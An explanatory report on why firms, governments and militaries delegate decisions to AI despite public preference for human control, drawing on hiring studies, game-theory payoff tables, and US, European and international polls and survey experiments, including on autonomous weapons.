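# Individual preferences for human control and institutional pressure to delegate decisions to AI

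## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and why outcomes can differ from wishes

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. An employer delegates when it lets software reject job applicants. Governments face the same choice when they decide benefit claims, as do armed forces when they select targets. Most people say they want humans to make consequential decisions, yet institutions keep giving more of these decisions to AI systems. Why would an institution delegate against the wishes of its members or the public, and can a majority that objects stop it?

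Hiring shows how outcomes can differ from wishes. Suppose a manager wants to read every application for a job herself. Recruiters now process roughly 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). At two minutes each, that is nearly ten hours of reading per hire, up from a little over three. Her firm's rivals use AI to screen the same number in minutes and phone the strongest candidates that afternoon. By the time she has finished reading, some of those candidates have accepted other offers. She still prefers to read the applications, but doing so now takes longer and risks losing strong candidates, so her firm may decide to have AI screen them instead. Competitive pressure is the loss an institution expects if it keeps humans deciding while its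 rivals do not.

Recruiters describe something close to this. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 of them in the United States in late 2025. One said of AI that "if you're not using it, you're gonna die", and another's company had made greater use of it a corporate goal for the coming year. Applicants added to the pressure by using AI to send more applications, which recruiters then used AI to filter. The interviews cannot show how common such pressure is. Surati and colleagues spoke only to people who had already used generative AI in hiring, so they would have missed any firm that did well without it.

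### From advice to action

People can delegate more or less of a decision to AI. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator plans and works alongside the AI, a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the AI leads, an approver signs off only in risky cases, and an observer watches. Such scales are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

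The largest step on any of these ladders is from advice to action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) identifies this as the point where a system's failures become unwanted events rather than bad advice. A poor ranking of applicants does harm only if somebody follows it, whereas a mistaken rejection email does harm once it is sent. How much harm an action does depends on whether anyone can undo it, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email.

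Engineers and lawyers often distinguish only three arrangements. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop watches and can stop the system, and a human out of the loop is not involved while it acts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes approval from supervision by what happens if the person does nothing. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop, regardless of their job title.

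*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates three things that a single scale of automation can obscure, namely how much of a task the AI performs, how involved the person stays and who directs the activity. People who wanted AI to lead also wanted more automation, but wanting to collaborate with AI was not independently linked to the amount of automation people wanted. Someone who is happy for AI to do most of the work may therefore still want to be involved, and a survey question about "how much" to automate will miss that.

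Approving every step is not always the best form of control, because AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions of their own, can make more decisions than anyone can review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She gains little from the agent if she has to approve each message, but she finds some harms too late if she only reviews broad patterns afterwards. The paper proposes that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, and revise them after inspecting what it did.

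### Real and nominal control

A person can make the final call, the last decision before an action, and still have only nominal control, meaning that they are formally in charge but lack the time, information or power to change the outcome. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. Yet AI had often drafted the job description, interview questions and scoring rubric, and then summarised the interview. One recruiter could advance the 15 per cent of applicants whom an AI agent had approved "almost blindly", and still felt in control because she was responsible for the decision.

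*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that real control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation may keep the right to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to run its services without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the system must not harm a person's career. This condition bears directly on competition. For example, a recruiter whose boss counts filled vacancies loses time with every override.

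Even reviewers with the time and authority to reject an AI's suggestion may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants doing an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with use, because people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention and lose the skills they would need to catch a mistake.

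People can still change results when they give a decision their attention. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used a working recruitment platform to compare lists of candidates that recruiters found by hand with lists from AI matching alone. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender, and more so when the recruiters deliberated longer, though a firm in a hurry will want to save that extra time.

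### Whose wishes

The members of an institution, its leaders, the people it decides about and the voting public may disagree about who should decide. In hiring, these groups are the recruiters, the executives, the applicants and the voters who shape employment law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and insists that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A chief executive who replaces the judgment of forty managers with one scoring system may gain control over whom the firm hires while each manager loses it.

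So an institution can delegate against the wishes of many people simply because its leaders want to, even without pressure from a rival. Not all members resist. One interviewee in the study by Surati and colleagues described a coworker who pressed for a company ChatGPT account, though the interviewee wondered whether the coworker needed it. Job applicants use AI to write their applications but dislike it when employers use AI to assess them. Axios reported figures from the hiring-software company Greenhouse in which 38 per cent of US applicants said they had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview.

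### One choice, three possible games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how an institution could delegate decisions to AI even when its leaders would rather not. In a simple example, two competing firms each choose whether to keep humans deciding or delegate to AI. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's, with higher numbers being better.

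| | Firm B keeps humans deciding | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps humans deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans deciding, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating, because delegating lets it reach the best candidates first. If B delegates, A gets 1 by keeping humans deciding and 2 by delegating. A therefore gains 1 by delegating whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both delegate and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had kept humans deciding.

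This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none made it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither firm has to distrust or even understand the other. The dilemma can also arise without rivalry between firms. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models users for whom relying on AI makes sense individually, but whose habits together lower the standards of knowledge they all share.

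The problem changes if a firm that delegates alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because candidates avoid it or its software makes embarrassing mistakes.

| | Firm B keeps humans deciding | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps humans deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans deciding, A now prefers to do so too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If B delegates, A still prefers to delegate too. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were sure the others would too. It has two stable outcomes, both firms holding back or both delegating, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, holding back brings A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while delegating brings 2 for certain. A should therefore keep humans deciding whenever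 *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would delegate even if it were certain that B would hold back.

Writers on the race between countries to build very powerful AI disagree on this point. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing, which they set out as a prisoner's dilemma with almost the same numbers as the first table. They think racing is far riskier than its supporters allow, and that a country can influence whether its opponent races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that the dangers of such a race make it an assurance problem, which it calls a trust dilemma. Ordinary firms rarely face stakes that high when they delegate decisions, so neither argument applies directly to hiring.

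Delegation may also be good for both firms. If AI picks better staff, the payoff in the first table when both delegate might rise from 2 to 4.

| | Firm B keeps humans deciding | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps humans deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each firm still delegates regardless of what the other does, but now both gain. An observer would see the same behavior as in the prisoner's dilemma, because both firms adopt AI and each cites the other's adoption as a reason. The observer would have to know the payoffs to tell whether both firms would have been better off not delegating.

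Those payoffs can depend on a single quantity, the risk of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both cut safety earn more in each round than two who both take care, but cutting safety adds to that risk. Over the whole game, two careful players each expect 59 points, and two who cut safety each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Both players therefore do better by cutting safety together if the risk is below about 13 per cent, and worse if it is above that.

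The available evidence on hiring does not yet show which table applies. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. An employer that uses the tool would see such a gain in both the trap and the happy case, which differ in what happens once rivals use it too. *Recruitment Is Broken*, from the human-resources association SHRM, reports that the average cost and time per hire both rose over three years in which generative AI spread. This fits the trap better, although much else changed in the labour market over the same years.

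All three tables also omit effects on anyone but the firms, such as the loss to a qualified applicant whom a filter wrongly rejects. Such a loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. Delegation that benefits both firms can still harm applicants, or it can help them if the software is fairer than the recruiter it replaces.

### What needs proof, and what could hold delegation back

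The worry that institutions will delegate against people's wishes combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **People prefer human control.** Surveys can support this, but a preference may be weak, or may change once a rival delegates.
- **Competition pushes institutions to delegate.** Adoption alone does not prove it, since leaders may delegate to save money or because the AI does the job better.
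- **The preference fails to restrain the push.** Both other claims could be true while law or custom keeps humans deciding. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, needs this failure to be widespread and lasting.

People's wishes could bind institutions through law, consumer choice, workplace refusal and agreements among rivals. Each works by changing the payoffs or the expectations behind them. In the first table, a firm's payoff is always 1 higher if it delegates, so any reduction of more than 1 in the payoff from delegating would reverse the choice for both firms. If the reduction applies only to Firm A, A keeps humans deciding, B delegates, and A's payoff is 1.

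A law can require human oversight from every competitor it covers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a safeguard for high-risk systems and requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laws can also change. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant working on defence surveillance said that national law, not technology, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions, and expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

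Consumers can take their money elsewhere, and applicants can walk out of an AI interview, but both need an alternative. Axios reported that about 63 per cent of US applicants have already faced an AI interviewer, and those who refuse will have fewer alternatives once most employers use one. Employees can refuse to use or build a system, at some risk to their jobs. They can also speak up together, though a statement harms an employer less than a walkout does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites one such statement, "Pacing the frontier", made by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026.

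Agreements among rival firms face different obstacles in different games. In an assurance problem, a believable sign that the other firm will hold back may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking its word, so the agreement needs penalties or repeated dealings in which one firm can punish the other later. Researchers have used formal models with many firms to study when such restraint survives. In both games, each firm must be able to see what its rival is doing, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival's recruiters read the applications or only click "approve".

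## What publics and workers say about who should decide

Most of the evidence that people prefer human control comes from opinion polls. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

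Respondents rated human control about 30 points higher than competition with China, far more than the poll's 2.9-point margin of error. Democrats and Republicans rated human control about equally, but Republicans cared more than Democrats about China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took the poll, objected to the competitive argument, which she summed up as "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it".

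More than one pollster has found that most people think AI is advancing too quickly. In February, 63 per cent chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though respondents could say they weren't sure, as 16 per cent did. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent in May. Few of these people seem to want AI abolished. In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

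But someone can want AI companies to slow down and still be happy for a bank to let software approve loans. Support for "human control" may also have little to do with loans, because the AP-NORC question left the phrase undefined. Respondents could take it to mean a person approving each decision, a government able to restrain AI companies, or machines that don't turn against people. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part, mentioned the film *Terminator*. Most respondents to the September CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The 8 in 10 figure is therefore good evidence that people want humanity to stay in charge of AI, but much weaker evidence about who they think should read job applications.

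### Who should make the final call

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, conducted for the National AI Opinion Monitor, that asked about particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or put first in line for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted no AI involved at all.

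Respondents could also accept AI as an assistant that does not make the final decision, and 34 per cent did so for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. Even including those who would let AI decide alone, fewer than 44 per cent accept any role for AI in hiring. Yet AI interviewers have already reached most US applicants, according to the figures in Axios, although this comparison does not explain why employers went ahead.

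Human control can be nominal even when AI is only meant to assist. The recruiter who advanced applicants "almost blindly" on an AI agent's approval made the final decision herself, so her firm would satisfy a respondent who wanted AI only to assist. That respondent might still object after watching her work. In the same survey, 76 per cent said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed.

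Unlike AP-NORC, Rutgers did not choose its respondents at random. A market research company filled quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region with people who answer surveys online, and the researchers then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can make up for a shortage of rural respondents, for example, but it cannot correct for differences in attitude between people who take online surveys and otherwise similar people who do not. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll, offers a partial check. Its interviewers dialled random numbers in March and reached 1,397 adults, 27 per cent of whom volunteered that they had never used AI tools. That leaves 73 per cent, almost the same as the 72 per cent of Rutgers' respondents who had used at least one major tool. This comparison covers AI use, not opinions about parole. Still,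 a sample would have to be extraordinarily skewed to turn majority support for AI making the final decision into less than 10 per cent.

People might want a human to decide only because they think AI makes more mistakes. In the YouGov poll, 43 per cent said that AI currently reasons worse than humans, and 21 per cent said that it reasons about as well. A preference based on this belief could fade as AI improves or as people learn what it can already do. People know little about AI. When Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48 per cent right on average, about what they would get by guessing if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only options. Daily users scored 49 per cent, though 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics.

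A Quinnipiac University poll tried to set accuracy aside by asking people to suppose that an AI tool was proven to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 per cent preferred to rely on both together, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. But the question did not compare AI's accuracy with that of AI and a human together. Respondents could reasonably have supposed that two readers catch more than one, so the 81 per cent may still have been choosing the option they thought most accurate. In total, 84 per cent wanted AI involved in some way and 95 per cent wanted a person involved, so most respondents were not rejecting AI.

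People may also accept AI more readily for medical scans than for parole because the patient and the hospital both want a correct reading. Someone has to lose when a decision settles who gets a job or who goes first for surgery. The polls don't test this idea, but it would explain why most people welcome AI that assists a radiologist while about half want no AI involved in setting medical priority.

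The stakes matter too. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,500 adults in March. They were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and much less so with AI diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxi. But the stakes can't be the only factor. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 per cent would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedules, and 15 per cent would be willing. Drawing up a schedule is about as routine as proofreading, but an AI supervisor would also be giving people orders.

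Familiarity with AI does not seem to have softened these views so far. Use of AI tools in the Rutgers surveys rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 72 per cent. But over the year to March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent in Quinnipiac's polls. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. These polls measure general feelings about AI, so a series that repeated the question about the final call over several years would be more useful here.

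### Europeans on decisions at work

A European Commission survey seems at first to show that Europeans hold very different views from the Americans Rutgers surveyed. More than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and over 70 per cent thought that they improve productivity. The Commission says a majority also supports using them to make decisions at work.

The European and American answers may differ because of how the questions were worded. The European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu, describes what appear to be the same European results, and reports that 53 per cent believe AI can support accurate decisions in the workplace. A person could believe that AI is able to support a decision and still refuse to let software turn down an applicant. If this was the question behind the Commission's majority, the European answers are compatible with the American ones.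 The portal also describes views on decision-making as more mixed than views on productivity, and the 84 per cent who told the Commission that AI at work needs careful management were not endorsing its unrestricted use by employers.

Europeans also resemble Americans in using AI heavily while wanting it restrained. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports on a second Commission survey, from February and March 2026, in which about 40 per cent said they used generative AI at least weekly and 69 per cent of users said they had increased their use over the past year. Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe’s digital agenda* reports that 80 per cent of respondents to the same survey said regulators should oversee AI development carefully to ensure safety, even if this constrains developers. Unlike most poll questions, this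 one mentions a drawback of oversight, but it would fall on developers.

### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) asked workers about individual tasks in their own jobs, since a worker may be glad to lose some tasks but not others. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do a task, supposing it could do it completely. They separately rated how involved they wanted to stay, using the five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from full automation to essential human control. The study covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

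*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that workers have coherent preferences that vary with the task, the worker and the setting. It also describes workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held with 54 knowledge workers from seven industries. Participants often expected generative AI to do menial work while a human reviewed the results, and they worried about losing skills and about dehumanisation. The wider public gave CBS similar answers. A single percentage for "workers who want automation" would mean little, because the same accountant may want to hand off data entry but keep talking to clients.

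Such questionnaires need to be worded as carefully as the polls. Shao and colleagues offered "would help me scale and handle higher output" as one reason for wanting automation. A worker might select it out of ambition, or because a manager has just raised the target. In the second case, competitive pressure has already shaped what the worker wants, but a researcher who sees only the selected answer will count it as the worker's own preference.

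A later study, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), gave the Human Agency Scale to workers and developers to compare how much human involvement each group favours. The workers' question was about how much of their collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers may not show what they want. An illustrator may think that AI could produce an effective drawing without her and still want to draw it. The comparison is still useful because developers decide what a tool does by default, long before any worker can object.

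What workers say they want may also have little to do with what they get. *From Tool to Agent* points out that preference studies ask what people want AI to do, whereas workers whose employer has already installed a system must live with the authority and accountability that came with it. The Rutgers survey gives an idea of how many have no say. Among employed adults, 44 per cent use AI for work, up from 32 per cent in late 2024, and 31 per cent say their job requires it. If everyone in the second group is also in the first, about seven in ten of those who use AI at work are required to. Some of them would no doubt use it anyway, but rising use at work does not prove that workers want AI there.

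### Priorities without a price

The AP-NORC respondents could rate human control, jobs, the environment and the economy as extremely important without choosing among them, and most rated all four highly. If about 80 per cent rate human control highly and a little under 50 per cent rate competition with China highly, at least a quarter of adults must rate both highly, because the two groups add up to well over 100 per cent. These ratings don't show which goal those people would give up.

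Small changes in the scale can also turn a minority into a majority. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent of the 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, but only 37 per cent gave it a 10. A 6 is barely above the middle of the scale, so many of the people in RAND's majority might have picked "somewhat important" from Pew's list, and opinion could be much the same in both polls.

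Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is easy to agree with, and that option did not mention falling behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is a better test because its poll mentioned that risk. In February, the firm asked 1,741 registered voters to weigh rules for AI against America's lead in developing it, and they consistently chose the rules. Voters thus still prefer caution when they have to weigh it against staying ahead, the goal politicians most often cite against it, at least while falling behind remains hypothetical.

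Respondents to these polls did not have to give anything up for human involvement, however. A bank that keeps loan officers may take a week to decide on an application that a rival using AI decides in a minute, and it may charge more. In a worldwide survey of over 18,000 people by the consultancy EY (2026), more than half named faster service and lower costs as AI's main advantages. Pollsters could ask how many extra days people would wait, or how much more they would pay, for a human to decide on their loan. The answers would be a better guide to customers' behavior, which competing banks care about, than another rating of importance.

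### What people's own use of AI reveals

Some of the people who want humans in charge already let AI act for them. In the same survey, EY found that 16 per cent of respondents had used systems that act on their behalf without human intervention. More were open to delegating small matters, with 36 per cent willing to trust AI to apply discounts automatically and 34 per cent willing to rely on it to handle customer service. EY advises companies on adopting AI and has an interest in such findings, though 16 per cent is a small share.

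It is consistent to let an AI agent shop for you and to oppose the use of scores in parole decisions. A shopper who lets an agent apply a discount code has chosen the agent, can switch it off and loses a few dollars if it fails. A prisoner whose parole depends on a score has none of these protections. Using agents is inconsistent only with objecting to all delegation, and few of the surveys found that objection.

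People who use AI do not necessarily approve of it. In a Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

Economists often prefer to infer what people want from their choices, because people bear the consequences of what they choose but not of what they tell a survey. This method can fail in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first of the three hiring games, a firm's choice to delegate reveals that it prefers 4 to 3 and 2 to 1. The choice can't reveal that the firm also prefers 3 to 2, meaning it would rather everyone held back than everyone delegated, because no firm can choose between those outcomes by itself. Similarly, if a job applicant writes her cover letters with AI because all the other applicants do, someone has to ask her to find out whether she would rather nobody did.

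Her answer could still be read in more than one way. In that game, the highest payoff, 4, goes to a firm that delegates while its rival does not. Some of the daily users who want AI strictly regulated may similarly want limits on employers and banks but not on their own assistants. Others might gladly accept a rule that also applied to them. Pollsters could distinguish the two groups by asking people whether they would give up their own AI tools if everyone else had to do the same.

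## How support for military AI changes when rivals have it

Some people want limits on AI only if everyone else accepts them too. Weapons are useful for studying these conditional preferences because a rival's weapons can threaten even someone who would rather nobody had them.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI, asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported the United States developing such weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed them first, 53 per cent supported American development and 32 per cent opposed it. Strong support rose from 12 to 25 per cent, according to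 Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

The balance of opinion reversed, but most individuals probably kept their view. If nobody switched from support to opposition, 39 per cent of adults support the weapons whatever other nations do, about one in seven supports them only if others go first, and 32 per cent oppose them even then. On that assumption, two-thirds of the original opponents stayed opposed. So a government that wants public backing for these weapons needs to convince only a small part of the public that a rival is ahead. That may not be hard, since 87 per cent in the same survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years.

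Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The main findings in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) concern AI use, trust and training, not weapons. Trust in AI was low and had hardly changed, although more people were using it.

Gallup asked about developing weapons, not using them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults that distinguished the two. In that poll, 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. Research without deployment suits someone whose support depends on what rivals do, since it keeps the weapon ready in case a rival goes ahead. But the rival can't be sure the research will stop there, and its citizens may now hear that an opponent is developing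 the weapon.

### From polls to experiments

When pollsters add a new fact and ask a question again, people may sense that the fact ought to matter and change their answers to fit. A survey experiment avoids this by randomly dividing respondents into groups, giving each group a slightly different text and asking everyone the same question. Because the groups are random, they should start with similar views on average, so any difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from the text.

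Suppose that 1,000 people read that a rival is building a weapon, while another 1,000 read nothing about rivals. If 52 per cent of the first group support the weapon, compared with 40 per cent of the second, the estimated effect is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 4. This comparison can measure the effect even if nobody notices that the news influenced them. But it gives only the net effect, so the news might have won over 12 per cent of people and put off none, or won over 20 per cent and put off 8.

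*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) provides early evidence that opinion on autonomous weapons depends on context. In an experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a later lecture, described in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that America's adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. That seems too strong, since about a third of adults still objected in Gallup's figures.

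Horowitz was building on a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which about 55 per cent of American adults opposed fully autonomous weapons (Carpenter, 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*). Military personnel, veterans and their families objected more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops objected most strongly, so the opposition is hard to attribute to squeamishness among people who know little about war.

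Campaigners for a ban cite such surveys partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The clause prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment could not measure that conscience. She thought researchers should ask people how they feel without prompting them, and let them explain why in their own words. She also considered the experiment biased, because it gave people reasons to favour the weapons but none to fear them.

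In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes attitudes and had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He chose scenarios that favoured autonomous weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. Some respondents did read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons, though none read that they were less effective. Horowitz also doubted that unprompted answers are neutral, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and many people have no settled opinion on such an unfamiliar subject.

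People's unprompted answers are probably the better guide to what they think is right, which is what matters for the Martens Clause. But voters will rarely judge autonomous weapons unprompted, because politicians and generals will tell them what rivals are doing. A preference that voters abandon when they hear this will not restrain a government. Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios still applies, because in a real debate opponents of the weapons would respond with stories such as civilians being killed by mistake. An experiment that mentions only the rival may therefore overstate how far opinion would move.

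### Supporting weapons and limits at once

People who come to support a weapon because a rival has it might still prefer that nobody had it. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, asked 2,500 people in the United States about developing lethal autonomous weapons and about international cooperation to limit them. Support for developing the weapons increased when people were told that rivals or allies were already doing so. However, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

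A citizen who saw the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma would want to build the weapon whatever rivals did. The news about rivals raised support, so at least some people must think the right choice depends on what other countries do. Support for limiting the weapons held up, which suggests that these people had not simply come to like them. They seem to see an assurance problem, in which the best outcome is that nobody has the weapons and the worst is that only the rival does.

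This inference is plausible but not certain. The experiment compares averages, so the people who came to support the weapons may not be the ones who favour limits. A more direct test would tell respondents that rivals had verifiably given the weapons up. Respondents would then want their own country to hold back if their preferences fit an assurance problem, but would still want it to build the weapons if they fit a prisoner's dilemma. Gallup's original question comes fairly close to this test because it left rivals out, and opponents outnumbered supporters. But many respondents who expect foreign AI attacks probably assumed that rivals were building such weapons anyway.

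DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. This explains the response to news about rivals better than the response to news about allies, whose weapons do not normally threaten the United States. People may take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons work, or that respectable countries find them acceptable. If people also follow the example of friendly countries, restraint by allies might reduce support for the weapons even before any rival agrees to limits.

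Gallup's surveys show a similar combination of views. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Since 53 per cent would support AI weapons if other nations developed them first, at least 33 per cent must hold both views. The question about rules was not specifically about weapons, but these people do not think competition justifies dropping every restraint.

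Mutual restraint requires each side to want it and, as in the hiring example, to be confident enough that its rival will hold back. Few people who expect a foreign government to attack with AI will have that confidence. A public could therefore prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still support its own government in building them.

### Six military uses in nine countries

Americans' views may be unusual, and armies use AI for much besides autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in early 2026 about six military uses of AI. Three were not lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence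 system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

Respondents rated each use from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place. The table shows the average ratings for three of the uses. Its last column shows, also from 1 to 7, how strongly people agreed that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control.

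| | Analysing satellite images | Identifying air-strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| **Finland** | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| **France** | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| **Germany** | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| **Italy** | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
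| **Spain** | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| **Taiwan** | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| **United Kingdom** | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| **United States** | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones. They rated the defence system that acts without human intervention lowest, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom.

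The average can be above 4 even when most people do not approve. For example, it would be 4.4 if 40 per cent of respondents answered 7, 20 per cent answered 4 and 40 per cent answered 2. The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages may make the public in these countries look more accepting than they are.

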